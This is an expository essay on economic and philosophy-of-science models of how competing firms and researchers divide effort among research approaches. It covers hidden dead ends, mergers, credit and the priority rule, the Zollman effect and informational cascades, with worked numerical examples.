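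A planner would put both firms on the risky line until one learned whether it works, and then move both to the safe line. Splitting them between the two lines would never be best. But a competing firm that discovers a dead end keeps quiet and switches to the safe line, where it has no competition while its rival continues on the dead end.

The secrecy causes too little work on good projects as well as too much on bad ones. A firm that hears nothing from its rival cannot tell whether the rival is still working or has quietly given up, and it grows more pessimistic the longer the silence lasts. Eventually the slower of the two firms leaves the risky line, even though that line may still be good and neither firm has found a problem with it.

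Akcigit and Liu chose numbers to resemble drug development. The risky line has a 17 percent chance of being good and is worth $1.4 billion if it is, while the safe line is worth $87 million. The slower firm gives up after 36 months without news. A firm that repeats a dead end its rival has already found wastes an average of 9.6 months if it is the slower firm and 11.4 if it is the faster one. Together, the firms spend an average of $499 million on research per successful risky drug, compared with $382 million if they shared everything.

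The total loss is 12 to 13 percent of the value that a planner would achieve. It remains at 12 percent even if the safe line's net return is only $1, because any return gives a firm a reason to keep its rival away from it. If the safe line were worth nothing, a firm would gain nothing by hiding a dead end. This sudden change comes from the assumption that sharing a failure is free. If writing up the result had even a small cost, firms might keep quiet anyway.

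As a remedy, Akcigit and Liu propose a mediator who makes a firm pay its rival whenever the rival reports a dead end. In the example with a $1 return, payments of 50 and 20 cents are enough to recover the $19.3 million loss. They do not suggest that the scheme is practical, since the right payments depend on the details of the model and somebody would have to verify that a dead end was real.

### Mergers and lower prices

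The remaining models again involve firms that work on one problem and choose which approaches to fund. In the previous section's example of Letina's model, two firms competed for a $100 million prize, and an approach that only one firm funded was worth $10 million to that firm.

Letina shows that a merger reduces both duplication and variety. Duplication falls because a merged firm has no reason to fund the same approach twice. Variety can fall because the merged firm has less to gain from a discovery. Suppose the two firms used to undercut each other and earned nothing, but after merging they can raise prices and earn $30 million from their existing product. A discovery that would raise this to $100 million is worth only $70 million to them, and each approach is worth $7 million instead of $10 million. The merged firm will therefore drop the approaches that cost between $7 million and $10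 million.

Other models are more favorable to mergers. *Duplicative research, mergers and innovation* shows that a merger can increase innovation by preventing duplication, and is more likely to do so when the firms' projects are highly correlated. If two projects would always succeed or fail together, closing one loses nothing and frees its budget. A research joint venture can have a similar effect without a full merger. In *Research Joint Ventures*, such a venture can let firms that are short of money stop funding the same approaches and spend the savings on new ones.

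Moraga‐González, Motchenkova and Nevrekar (2022) let firms divide their investment between projects that differ in both profit and public value. In their model, a merger moves investment from the more profitable project to the less profitable one. This helps consumers if the first project is more profitable because firms can keep a larger share of its public value, but hurts them if firms keep a smaller share.

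Some duplication also benefits consumers, because a second success lowers the price. Suppose a new product costs nothing to make and would be worth $100 million to its buyers if it were free. With a straight-line demand curve, a monopolist earns $50 million, its customers gain $25 million, and the other $25 million is lost because the price puts off some buyers. If a second firm succeeds and competition drives the price to zero, the public recovers the lost $25 million. But the firms then earn nothing, so neither has a reason to duplicate the other's work.

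Competition can then produce too much variety. Suppose approach A succeeds with probability 0.5 and approach B, independently, with probability 0.1. Two firms on A would succeed or fail together and never earn a profit, so one of them chooses B, where it expects to earn $2.5 million. The public's expected gain is $50 million if both firms work on A but $42.5 million if one works on B, even though working on B raises the chance of getting the product from 50 to 55 percent. A planner would put a firm on B only if B's chance of success were above 25 percent.

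### Whether the number of firms matters

In Sah and Stiglitz's model, a project pays only if all the others fail, and the number of firms does not affect how many projects the market undertakes. Suppose that a lone success earns $100 million, each project costs $10 million, and each independently has a 50% chance of success. The first project adds $50 million in expected earnings, the second $25 million, the third $12.5 million and the fourth $6.25 million. The fourth would add less than it costs, so the market undertakes three projects, whether one firm runs all of them or three firms run one each.

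Sah and Stiglitz (1987) repeated their conclusion that the market chooses the best projects for its budget in the published version, *The Invariance of Market Innovation to the Number of Firms*. This conclusion needs qualifying because, as Farrell and colleagues point out, the price is lower when two different firms succeed than when one firm succeeds twice, so it matters to consumers which firms run the projects.

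Iidaka (2000), in *A Note on the 'Invariance of Market Innovation'*, rejects Sah and Stiglitz's claim that the invariance result holds in a wide range of situations. Farrell and colleagues show that it holds only if a success is worth nothing to a firm when another firm also succeeds, and if the value of a lone success doesn't depend on the number of rivals.

Neither condition holds if the firms fix prices together and share sales equally, but do their research separately and cannot license the results. Each firm then wants its own research to succeed, because a rival's discovery does not lower its costs. Adding firms can increase the number of projects, but it never benefits the public in this example. Each discovery lowers the cost of a smaller part of the industry's output, so more variety is a sign of waste.

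Farrell and colleagues give a numerical example in which firms choose how much to produce and do not fix prices together. The total number of projects is highest with four firms, but the public does best with six, because lower prices more than make up for having fewer projects. Beyond six firms, further price drops no longer make up for the lost projects.

The number of projects can also be misleading when firms get better at choosing them. Suppose a lone success still earns $100 million and each project still costs $10 million, but each has only a 20 percent chance of success. Firms will undertake four projects, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 59 percent. If better selection raises each project's chance to 50 percent, firms will undertake only three, but the chance of at least one success rises to 87.5 percent. Farrell and colleagues show that better selection can either increase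 or reduce the number of projects, but always makes a solution more likely.

### Too much variety from blocking rivals

Patents can also make firms spread their research too widely. Farrell and colleagues consider two research paths that lead to equally good ways of cutting costs. Each firm can work on both paths, but only one firm can patent each, and a patent on one does not block the other.

Suppose a firm earns $100 million if it alone has a patent, and $20 million if its rival patents the other path. A firm that is sure to succeed on path A would lose $80 million if its rival succeeded on path B. If the rival had an even chance of success, winning B first would protect an expected $40 million. The public gains nothing from the firm's second discovery, because the firm needs only one way of cutting costs. But the more likely a firm is to succeed on one path, the more it wants to win the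 other. It may therefore work on both even when concentrating on one would be more efficient.

A similar motive can arise without patents. If trained researchers are scarce, a firm may expand its work on a path partly to make it more expensive for rivals to hire them.

The wish to keep a monopoly had the opposite effect in the previous section, where two firms with one project each raced for the same technology. A firm with one project can block its rival only by pursuing the same technology, whereas a firm with several can try to pursue every available one. The organizations' size therefore affects both the direction and the strength of the bias.

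The table compares the main models of competition between firms or researchers.

| Model | What they choose | How rewards are shared | Direction of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and Maskin | An approach to one problem | The best result wins everything, or a lone success pays more than a tie | Too similar, if unusual approaches cost more or succeed less often |
| Bhattacharya and Mookherjee | How risky and how correlated to be | Winner takes all | None toward correlation itself |
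| Hopenhayn and Squintani | A problem | Equal expected shares for everybody on the problem | Too many on high-return problems; none if moving is free and effort is never duplicated |
| Bryan and Lemus | An invention to pursue | The inventor keeps part of the public value | Too easy or too difficult |
| Akcigit and Liu | A risky or a safe line, and when to switch | Winner takes all on each line | Repeated dead ends, and giving up too early |
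| Letina | Which of many approaches to fund | Tied winners keep less when competition is fiercer | Too little variety in many markets |
| Sah and Stiglitz | How many projects to run, and how much to spend on each | A success pays only if no other firm succeeds | None in the choice of projects for a given budget |
| Farrell and colleagues, with blocking patents | How much to work on each of two paths | One patent per path, with the highest profit for a sole patent holder | Too much variety is possible |

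## When researchers seek truth or credit instead of profit

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argued that researchers who care only about the truth can all end up working on the same thing, and that researchers who want fame may do better as a group. If he is right, university scientists and nonprofit researchers can crowd into the same projects even though they rarely sell their discoveries and so aren't racing for profit.

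### Researchers who want to be right

Kitcher, a philosopher of science, begins with the phlogiston theory, which held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. He imagines that one morning in 1787 the evidence gave this theory a probability of 0.51 and Lavoisier's new chemistry 0.49, and that an experiment at noon reversed the two figures. If chemists always worked on the likelier theory, they would all have worked on phlogiston in the morning and switched to Lavoisier's chemistry as soon as they heard the news. Because the evidence was so evenly balanced, a planner would have kept some chemists on each theory throughout.

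In Kitcher's model, having all the chemists work on one theory is worth, say, 1 if the theory is true and −1 if it is false. If the theory has a 51% chance of being true, the expected value is only 0.02. Dividing the chemists between the two theories has value only if the true theory overcomes its current problems. But even if that happens half the time and is then worth only 0.5, dividing them has an expected value of 0.25.

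Kitcher thinks science has sometimes benefited from people who were probably unreasonable. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift anyway.

A scientist can believe one theory and work on another, but she needs a reason to work on the theory she thinks is probably false. If a chemist wants to reach the truth herself, the likelier theory is the better choice. She has a reason to choose the other only if she wants the community to reach the truth, regardless of who gets there first. Some alignment researchers may have this goal.

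### How competition for credit spreads researchers out

Kitcher's other example is a molecule whose structure chemists want to discover. Suppose there are twenty chemists and two methods. With unlimited staff, X-ray crystallography would succeed with probability 0.6, and building models by guesswork with probability 0.3. Each chemist added to a method closes about 18 percent of the remaining gap between its current chance of success and that limit. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumes the two methods never both succeed.

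If every chemist picks the method more likely to work, all twenty choose crystallography, and their chance of finding the structure is 59 percent. A planner would put twelve on crystallography and eight on model building, which raises the chance to 78.5 percent.

Now suppose the chemists want a prize, and everybody who used the successful method is equally likely to get it. With all twenty on crystallography, each has a 2.9 percent chance of the prize. The first chemist to leave for model building would have a 5.4 percent chance. Others follow until fifteen remain on crystallography and nobody can gain by moving. The chance of finding the structure is then 76 percent, much better than the truth-seekers' chance. But the prize-seekers still put too many people on the better method because, as in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, part of a newcomer's chance of winning is taken from the people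 already using it.

Competition for credit can keep everyone on one method when the alternatives need a critical mass of people. Suppose there are 100 chemists, and each method needs 30 to reach its full potential but makes very little progress with only a few. Dividing the chemists could raise the chance of success from 60 to 90 percent. But with everyone on crystallography, each has a 0.6 percent chance of the prize, and a chemist who left alone would have about 0.1 percent, so nobody leaves. By Kitcher's formula, a group of eight would gain by leaving together, and others would then follow. He concludes that a community can be more flexible if laboratory directors can move their whole staff at once.

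### The priority rule

Scientists generally give the credit for a discovery to whoever made it first, even if others were close behind. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that this *priority rule* divides researchers among approaches in the way that most benefits society. As Rubin and Schneider (2021) explain the idea in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, scientists weigh an approach's chance of success against the credit they could expect if it succeeded, so the most promising approach attracts the most people but not all of them.

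Under the priority rule, the first team to succeed gets all the credit and the runner-up gets nothing. If two teams would both succeed and each is equally likely to be first, each can expect half the credit, so the tied-winner share is effectively one half, not zero. In the earlier example of two approaches with chances of 50 and 30 percent, two teams competing for priority would both choose the 50 percent approach, although a planner would put one team on each. The priority rule therefore spreads researchers out more than giving every successful team full credit would, but less than society needs.

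Strevens's defense also depends on published discoveries being correct. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, argues that the defense relies on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate, and that the priority rule discourages scientists from checking whether they do. If many findings are wrong, a second team that gets the same result has contributed something, even though the rule gives it no credit.

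Rubin and Schneider object that no central authority awards credit. Individual scientists credit whomever they associate with a discovery, who is not always the person who made it first. Thomas Schelling is famous for a checkerboard model of how neighborhoods become segregated, but James Sakoda had developed a more general model about twenty years earlier. In Rubin and Schneider's model, prestige can accumulate among well-connected scientists even if all are unbiased and equally skilled. They argue that this can move researchers away from the best division of labor. A poorly connected scientist has less to gain from being first, so her choice of project depends partly on who is likely to hear about her work.

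### Giving credit unevenly

Unfair credit might spread researchers out if fair credit leads them to crowd onto the same projects. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren studied this possibility in a model that *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects*, a course project by Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018), restates and extends. In the model, each researcher chooses one project. Projects differ in importance and difficulty, and researchers on the same project succeed independently. The credit for solving a project equals its importance and is split equally among those who succeed.

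Suppose two researchers can choose between an easy problem worth 10, which each has a 90% chance of solving, and a hard problem worth 90, which each has a 5% chance of solving. If both work on the easy problem, each can expect 4.95 in credit. Moving to the hard problem would bring only 4.5, so both stay, and the total expected value is 9.9. With one researcher on each problem, the total would be 13.5.

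The community can correct this by giving more credit for solving the hard problem than the solution is worth. If it gives 100 in credit for a solution worth 90, a researcher can expect 5 from the hard problem, and one of the two researchers will switch to it. According to *The Authorship Dilemma* (2012), Kleinberg and Oren's main finding is that a research community may have to over-reward its key challenges to make sure somebody solves them.

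Favoring one researcher can also produce the best allocation. Suppose that when both researchers solve the easy problem, the more famous one gets all the credit. The other then earns credit on that problem only if the famous researcher fails, which makes it worth 0.9 to her, so she moves to the hard problem. Merton called the tendency of famous scientists to get more than their share of credit the Matthew effect. It works in this example because the less famous researcher earns exactly what she adds. But it is hard on her and might drive her out of research, a possibility the model leaves out.

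Carmon and colleagues point out that someone has to calculate Kleinberg and Oren's corrections centrally. They also doubt that two researchers who make the same discovery each get half the credit, because later papers tend to cite both. If each successful researcher got full credit, the crowding could be much worse. Suppose ten researchers each choose one of ten problems and are sure to solve it. Nine of the problems are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 1.1. All ten would choose the tenth, producing a total value of 1.1 instead of the 10.1 they would produce if each chose a different problem.

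Fear of being scooped may improve how researchers divide themselves among projects. Carmon and colleagues add a penalty for researchers whose chosen problem somebody else solves. Without the penalty, the best allocation of identical researchers can be worth almost twice as much as an equilibrium. A suitable penalty reduces this worst-case ratio to below 1.5. In simulations with 50 identical researchers and 100 projects, it also improved the average result by more than 10 percentage points.

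### The pull toward small variations

Researchers may neglect new ideas even if they never duplicate each other's projects. In the model in Mandler (2011), *Maximizing the value of science*, scientists choose projects one after another. Each knows how valuable all the earlier projects were and picks the new project with the highest expected value. This is usually a slight variation on something that has already worked, because another project in a successful field is expected to be worth more than the first project in an unknown one.

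Suppose that ten scientists have yet to choose a project, and that each further project in an established field is worth 1. The first project in a new field is worth 5 or −5 with equal probability, and later projects in that field are worth about the same as the first. If everyone stays in the established field, the total is 10. If the first scientist tries the new field, her own project is worth 0 on average. Half the time, the nine others follow her and produce 5 each. Otherwise, they choose the established field and produce 1 each. The expected total is therefore 27. But if the first scientist cares only about her own project, she will choose the established field, where it is worth 1 instead of an average of 0.

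The new field's risk makes it valuable, because later scientists can build on a success and ignore a failure. A new field may also branch into several lines of work, so if one disappoints, scientists can turn to the others.

Mandler shows that less communication can help, because a scientist who hasn't heard about the established field may have to start a new one. In the late 1960s, many particle physicists dropped quantum field theory for the fashionable "bootstrap model". A group in the Soviet Union, far from this fashion, kept working on the gauge theories that later became the basis of the standard model of particle physics. In Akcigit and Liu's model, by contrast, secrecy does harm because it makes firms repeat each other's dead ends. Mandler assumes that such repetition doesn't happen, so his model leaves out this harm of isolation.

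Mandler finds that the desire for citations only sometimes leads scientists to start more new fields. Later work would cite the founders of a field, but only if the field succeeds, so the expected citations may still be too few to justify starting one. Under other parameter values in his model, scientists who seek citations start too many fields. Unlike in an informational cascade, all the scientists in his model have the same information, so none has to guess what the others know.

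### How shared information can narrow a search

Nakajima, an investor, uses an example with sixteen boxes to show that a group can become better informed and less successful at the same time. One box contains a prize, and each of eight searchers can open one box. Each searcher gets a private clue that names the right box 20 percent of the time and otherwise names one of the other fifteen at random.

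If all the searchers follow their own clues, they miss the prize only when all eight clues are wrong. The chance of this is 0.8 multiplied by itself eight times, or about 17 percent, so they find the prize 83 percent of the time.

Now suppose they pool their clues. The box with the most clues pointing to it is the right one 38 percent of the time, almost twice as often as the box in a single clue. A searcher who only wants to be right should therefore open it. But if all eight do so, the group's chance of finding the prize is also 38 percent, because they open only one box. They would have a 50 percent chance if they ignored the clues and opened eight different boxes.

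| How the searchers choose | Chance that any one searcher is right | Average number of different boxes | Chance that the group finds the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone opens the pooled best guess | 38% | 1.0 | 38% |
| Everyone sees the pooled clues and competes for a share of the prize | 34% | 2.7 | 60% |
| Everyone follows their own clue | 20% | 6.2 | 83% |
| A coordinator assigns the eight likeliest boxes | 11% | 8.0 | 86% |

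As one column of percentages rises, the other falls. A coordinator makes the group more successful by assigning most searchers to boxes that are unlikely to be right. Competition for the prize spreads searchers out somewhat, as in Kitcher's example, but they all use the same ranking, so they still crowd onto the top few boxes.

A little conformity also does harm. If one of the eight searchers ignores her own clue and opens the pooled best guess, the group's chance of success falls from 83 to 79 percent. At least one clue always points to that box, so she adds nothing by opening it too.

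Private clues work this well only because they are independent. Nakajima also considers searchers who may repeat a clue from a common source, as researchers who read the same papers might. If each searcher repeats the common clue half the time, searchers who follow their own clues find the prize 66 percent of the time. If each repeats it 90 percent of the time, they find the prize only 32 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for competing searchers and 62 percent for a coordinator. So letting all researchers follow their own judgment may produce little variety if their judgments are based on the same sources.

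The strength of the clues also matters. As the number of boxes and searchers grows, the pooled best guess becomes almost certain to be right if each clue keeps a 20 percent chance of being right. But if the clues get weaker as the number of boxes grows, the most popular box is almost always a false lead.

### Paying only a sole finder

The sole-rescue rule pays a searcher only if she finds the prize alone, so the searchers can share all their clues and still spread out. A searcher who shares a box earns nothing, so she gains by moving to an empty one, which always exists because there are more boxes than searchers. Once everyone has a separate box, anyone whose box is less likely to hold the prize than an empty one will also move. The searchers stop moving only when they occupy the eight boxes most likely to hold the prize, which are the ones a coordinator would have chosen.

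As with the two firms earlier, this guarantee covers only *pure-strategy* equilibria, in which nobody chooses at random, and the searchers still have to settle who takes which box. If the clues contained no information, for example, each searcher could also pick one of the sixteen boxes at random in equilibrium. They would find the prize only 40 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if they opened eight different boxes.

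The proof also assumes that the searchers have already pooled their clues. A searcher who will be paid only if she alone makes the find may prefer to keep a good clue to herself. A funder who wants searchers to share clues and pursue varied projects might therefore have to pay them separately for sharing.

The sole-rescue rule matches each person's reward exactly to their contribution, but an approximate match may be enough. Bachrach, Syrgkanis and Vojnović (2013) study people who divide their effort among several projects, as scientists do when they write papers with different coauthors. They show that simple rules rewarding people roughly in proportion to what they add produce close to the greatest possible total value, even if people are unsure of one another's abilities. In some natural cases, the equilibrium reaches almost 95 percent of that value.

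### Whether researchers should communicate less

The philosopher Kevin Zollman found that a community of researchers can be more likely to reach the truth if its members communicate less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* calls this the *Zollman effect*. In his models, researchers repeatedly choose among several methods and learn from their own results and those of their neighbors in a network. When everybody is connected, an unlucky run of results can lead the whole community to abandon the better method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

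Suppose, for example, that an old treatment works half the time and a new one works 60 percent of the time, though nobody knows this yet. Three researchers each try the new treatment on five patients and give it up if it fails more often than it works. If they pool their results, there is a 21 percent chance that they all give it up. If each looks only at her own results, she has a 32 percent chance of giving it up, but the chance that all three do is only 3 percent. Each researcher is more likely to be wrong when she works alone, but at least one is more likely to keep testing the better treatment.

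The benefit mostly disappears if the problem is easier. If the new treatment works 80 percent of the time, researchers who pool their results abandon it only 0.4 percent of the time, so isolation could reduce that error rate very little. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) tested Zollman's model with many different settings and similarly found that less communication helps only in a small range of cases where learning is especially difficult, for example because there are few researchers, they have little data, and the methods differ only slightly.

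According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later models find that stubborn researchers, or funders who deliberately support different approaches, can also keep a community from agreeing too soon. Stubborn researchers can still share their results, but they are slower to accept good evidence. Conformist researchers, who want to agree with their neighbors, may not pass on good information that contradicts their neighbors' views.

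Nakajima regards restricting communication as a second-best solution because it preserves variety only by withholding useful evidence. He prefers sharing the evidence and assigning researchers to different projects. But in his main example, a coordinator who sees all the clues raises the chance of finding the prize by less than three percentage points, compared with searchers who follow their own independent clues. The advantage grows to 34 points when each searcher repeats the common clue 95 percent of the time. Coordination therefore helps most when researchers already have nearly the same information.

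## Copying because others may know more

In the search with sixteen boxes, each searcher saw either all the clues or only her own. Researchers are often in between, because they can see which approach another laboratory has chosen but not all the evidence behind the choice. Two papers showed that people who sensibly learn from each other's choices can waste most of their combined evidence. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives academics who choose a "hot" topic as one example. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) named the phenomenon an informational cascade.

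In the basic version of both models, a person's reward depends only on whether her own choice is right. She isn't competing for a prize or copying others to impress an employer, which is the motive in reputational herding.

### Four directors and one approach

The simplest model comes from the later survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues. Suppose laboratory directors decide one after another whether to adopt a new approach, which has an even chance of being promising. Each director has run a pilot study, which gives a favorable result 70 percent of the time if the approach is promising and 30 percent of the time if it isn't. Directors can see earlier directors' choices but not their pilot results. A director whose evidence is evenly balanced follows her own pilot.

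Each favorable result multiplies the odds that the approach is promising by 7/3, and each unfavorable result divides them by 7/3, so one favorable and one unfavorable result cancel out.

Ann chooses first and adopts the approach because her pilot is favorable. Bob can infer her result from her choice. If his own pilot is also favorable, the chance that the approach is promising rises to 84.5 percent, and he adopts it too. If his pilot is unfavorable, the two results cancel out, and he follows his own result and rejects the approach. His choice therefore reveals his result in both cases.

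If Bob adopts the approach, Carol knows of two favorable results. Even if her own is unfavorable, favorable results still outnumber unfavorable ones by one, and the approach has a 70 percent chance of being promising. She therefore adopts it whatever her pilot shows, which puts her in an informational cascade. Dan learns nothing from her choice, because she would have made it anyway. He is in the same position as Carol and also adopts, as does everyone after him.

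| Director | Choices seen | Chance the approach is promising, if own pilot is favorable | The same, if own pilot is unfavorable | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | None | 70% | 30% | Follows own pilot |
| Bob | One adoption | 84.5% | 50% | Follows own pilot |
| Carol | Two adoptions | 92.7% | 70% | Adopts either way |
| Dan | Three adoptions | 92.7% | 70% | Adopts either way |

If Bob had rejected the approach, Carol would have known that the first two results canceled out. She would have followed her own pilot, just as Ann did, and Dan would have been in Bob's position. If Ann and Bob had both rejected it, everybody after them would have rejected it too.

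### How often a cascade is wrong

Let p be the probability that a pilot points the right way, and take the directors in pairs, starting with Ann and Bob. Both pilots in a pair are right with probability p² and both are wrong with probability (1 − p)². Otherwise they disagree, the two choices cancel out, and the next pair starts afresh. Sooner or later a pair agrees and a cascade begins. The chance that it is correct is therefore

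p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

When p is 0.7, this is 0.49/0.58, or about 0.845, so 15.5 percent of cascades are wrong. Cascades also start quickly, after an average of about 3.4 directors have used their own pilots, and the chance that one hasn't begun after ten directors is 1.3 percent.

Copying makes sense for Carol, who would be right only 70 percent of the time if she relied on her own pilot. But together the directors have far more evidence than they use. If nine of them pooled their results and followed the majority, they would be right about 90 percent of the time, and with 25 results they would be right about 98 percent of the time. The cascade is right only 84.5 percent of the time, even if a thousand directors join it.

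Copying wastes the most information when each person's evidence is weak. If each pilot study is right only 51 percent of the time, a cascade is right 52 percent of the time, while the majority of 10,000 such studies would be right about 98 percent of the time.

These figures depend on what people do when their evidence is balanced. Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992) assume that people flip a coin in that case. Bob might then adopt the approach despite an unfavorable pilot, so his adoption is weaker evidence, but Carol still copies him. Under this rule, about a quarter of cascades are wrong when p is 0.7.

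### The power of early choices

The outcome depends on the order in which the evidence arrives, which economists call *path dependence*. If the first two pilots are favorable and the next two are unfavorable, everybody adopts the approach, but if the same four results arrive in the reverse order, everybody rejects it.

Banerjee gives an extreme example in which 100 people choose between two restaurants. Everyone starts with the belief that restaurant A has a 51 percent chance of being better. Ninety-nine people receive private evidence for B, but the one person with evidence for A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's evidence cancels the first person's, so she falls back on the initial belief and also goes to A. She would have gone there whatever her own evidence was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. The same is true for everyone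 after that, so they all go to A.

If the second person had acted on her own evidence, the third would have learned of it and chosen B, and so would everybody else. Banerjee calls this harm to later people a "herd externality". Unlike the externality in a research race, it affects what others know rather than what they earn.

We can estimate its size with the four directors. Suppose Ann and Bob have adopted the approach, and the others know that Carol will follow her own pilot. Following her pilot instead of copying Ann and Bob lowers her chance of being right from 84.5 to 70 percent. The chance for directors who choose much later rises from 84.5 to almost 90 percent, because two unfavorable pilots in a row can now stop the cascade. In a group of eight or more, the others' total gain exceeds Carol's loss, but she has no reason to consider their gain.

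Having better-informed people choose first can make a cascade more likely to be wrong. If Ann's pilot were 71 percent reliable and everybody else's 70 percent, Bob would always defer to her. The cascade would then rest on her pilot alone and be right only 71 percent of the time. Publishing a single 71 percent reliable result before anyone chose would have the same effect. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues note that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which keeps junior judges from following senior ones.

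### Why cascades are fragile

Because a cascade rests on little evidence, a small amount of new evidence can stop it. Suppose a thousand directors have adopted the approach and somebody then publishes one unfavorable result, as reliable as a single pilot. The chance that the approach is promising falls from 84.5 to 70 percent. If the next director's own pilot is also unfavorable, her evidence is evenly balanced. She then rejects the approach despite the thousand earlier adoptions, because she knows that nearly all of them were copies.

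Conformity for other reasons usually becomes more stable as it spreads. For example, if laboratories use the same software so that they can exchange data, each new user gives the others another reason to keep it.

Even a few public results can make a correct cascade more likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992) calculate the effect for a thousand people who choose in turn, each with evidence that is 75 percent reliable. The chance that they end up in the correct cascade is 81 percent if nobody publishes any results, 86 percent with an average of one published result, and 98 percent with an average of ten.

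The mere suspicion that circumstances have changed can also end a cascade. In another of their examples, there is a 5 percent chance that the right choice changes after the first hundred people have chosen. The next person can no longer rely on the old cascade, so she follows her own evidence, and a new cascade forms. The chance that behavior reverses is more than 9 percent, almost twice the chance that the right choice has changed.

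The paper suggests tonsillectomy, the removal of the tonsils, as a possible real example of a cascade. Surgeons performed it on millions of children without good evidence that most needed it, and it later became less common. In England in 1938, the rate was half the national average in some regions and three times the average in others. Cascades would produce such arbitrary local variation, but so would differences in what local surgeons had learned from their teachers.

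### Finer choices

Dan cannot infer Carol's pilot result from her choice, partly because she has only two options. Suppose instead that each director spends a share of her budget on the new approach equal to the chance that it is promising. After two earlier favorable pilots, Carol would spend 92.7 percent if her own pilot was favorable and 70 percent if it was not. Dan could then infer her result from that share, so the evidence would keep accumulating.

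This works only if every change in belief changes the choice. Suppose no director may spend more than 75 percent of her budget on the approach. If the first three pilots are favorable, Dan will want to spend at least 84.5 percent whatever his own pilot shows, so he spends the maximum. This starts a cascade in which everybody after him also spends the maximum.

People can still copy each other when they have many options, if only exactly the right one pays. In Banerjee's main model, people search a continuous range of options for the one that works. Some have a private lead, which may be false, and the others have none. Once someone without a lead copies an earlier choice, later searchers choose that option too, unless their own lead points to another option that somebody has already chosen.

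If a is the probability of having a lead and b the probability that a lead is right, the chance that nobody ever tries the right option is

(1 − a)(1 − b) / (1 − a(1 − b)),

however many people search. If half of the searchers have leads and a fifth of the leads are right, this chance is two in three. If the same people could not see one another's choices, about one in ten would find the right option, so a large group would be almost certain to include somebody who did.

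This result is more relevant to research portfolios than the model with Ann and Bob, which measures how many people choose correctly rather than whether anyone does.

### Stronger evidence and different aims

In the example, no director's evidence can be more than 70 percent reliable. Suppose instead that a director facing a cascade in favor of an approach got an unfavorable result from a pilot that was 95 percent reliable. She would put the chance that the approach is promising at only 22 percent and reject it. If the others knew that some directors had such strong evidence, her rejection would make them reconsider.

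Economists call private evidence *bounded* if there is a limit to how convincing one person's evidence can be. Smith and Sørensen's 1996 working paper, *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, showed that wrong herds can arise only if private evidence is bounded. If it is unbounded, somebody eventually has strong enough evidence to overturn a mistake. The working paper also distinguished herds from cascades, since people may all settle on the same choice even though each would still have switched if her own evidence had been strong enough. Smith and Sørensen (2000) built on it in a paper of the same title.

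Somebody with such evidence can take a very long time to come along, so in practice people who are learning extremely slowly may look the same as people who have stopped learning.

The 2000 paper also considers people with different preferences. Learning can then stop while people continue to make different choices, because nobody can tell whether an earlier choice reflected evidence or preference. A field can therefore have several popular approaches even when researchers are learning nothing from each other's choices among them.

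### Explaining the reasons

If directors published all their pilot results, later directors would have more and more evidence and would almost certainly end up choosing correctly. They would then all make the same choice without copying one another.

Partial communication may not prevent wrong cascades. Cao and Hirshleifer (2002), in *Taking the Road Less Traveled*, consider people who can ask the person just before them for everything she knows. If asking has any cost, wrong cascades remain possible. Once the previous person is likely enough to be right, hearing her reasons is no longer worth the cost, so the next person copies her choice without asking and has no reasons to pass on.

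Reading papers also takes time, so scientists often rely on later papers' descriptions of a finding instead of the original. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues cite Greenberg's study, which traced unfounded claims through chains of citations in the medical literature. They suggest that cascades may occur in the beliefs scientists express as well as in their choices.

So far, everyone has understood which choices were copies. A director who mistook ten adoptions for ten independent favorable pilots would be more than 99.9 percent sure that the approach was promising, when the right figure might be 84.5 percent. The longer such a cascade lasted, the surer people would become, so it would no longer be fragile. Overconfidence in one's own evidence can have the opposite effect, because a director who trusts her own pilot too much will reveal its result by acting on it. (Laboratory experiments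 can test which of these mistakes people actually make.)

### Seeing how earlier choices turned out

The results that research eventually produces mostly concern approaches people have tried, so they may not correct every mistake. Cao and Hirshleifer give an example with an established project worth 1 and a new project worth either 2 or 0. Suppose the new project has a 49 percent chance of being the better one, and private evidence is again 70 percent reliable.

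If the first person's evidence is unfavorable, she chooses the established project. Even if the second person's evidence is favorable, the two pieces cancel out, and he chooses the established project too, because a 49 percent chance of 2 is worth slightly less than 1. So does everybody else. They can all see how well the established project does, but they learn nothing about the new one. If the new project is better, there is a 30 percent chance that nobody ever tries it.

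If the first person does try the new project, everybody learns its true value and chooses correctly from then on. In a variant of the model where results differ from person to person, a run of bad results can end a cascade. The published version of the paper, *Taking the road less traveled* (Cao, Han and Hirshleifer, 2011), finds that communication can make decisions less accurate on average, because early results may lead people to copy sooner and so reveal less of their own evidence.

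### Waiting and paying for evidence

A fixed order of choice is unrealistic, since a laboratory can often wait to see what others do. Waiting is less useful to people with better evidence, so they tend to move earlier. In a model by Zhang that Bikhchandani and colleagues describe in their survey, nobody knows how good the others' evidence is. Everybody waits until the best-informed person acts, and then all the others immediately copy her, so the cascade rests on one person's evidence.

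When the only choice is whether to start a particular project or wait, other people's inaction can discourage a director too. A director who sees that nobody has started may conclude that the others have unfavorable evidence. Directors may also wait too long because each hopes that somebody else will go first and reveal information.

The directors got their pilot results for free. Suppose instead that each pilot costs a small amount and directors run one only if it is worth the money. Ann runs hers. Bob would be right 70 percent of the time whether he copied her or ran his own pilot, because his result would either agree with her choice or leave the evidence balanced. He therefore doesn't pay for one. Carol knows this and doesn't pay either, so everybody relies on Ann's pilot, and the cascade is right 70 percent of the time instead of 84.5 percent.

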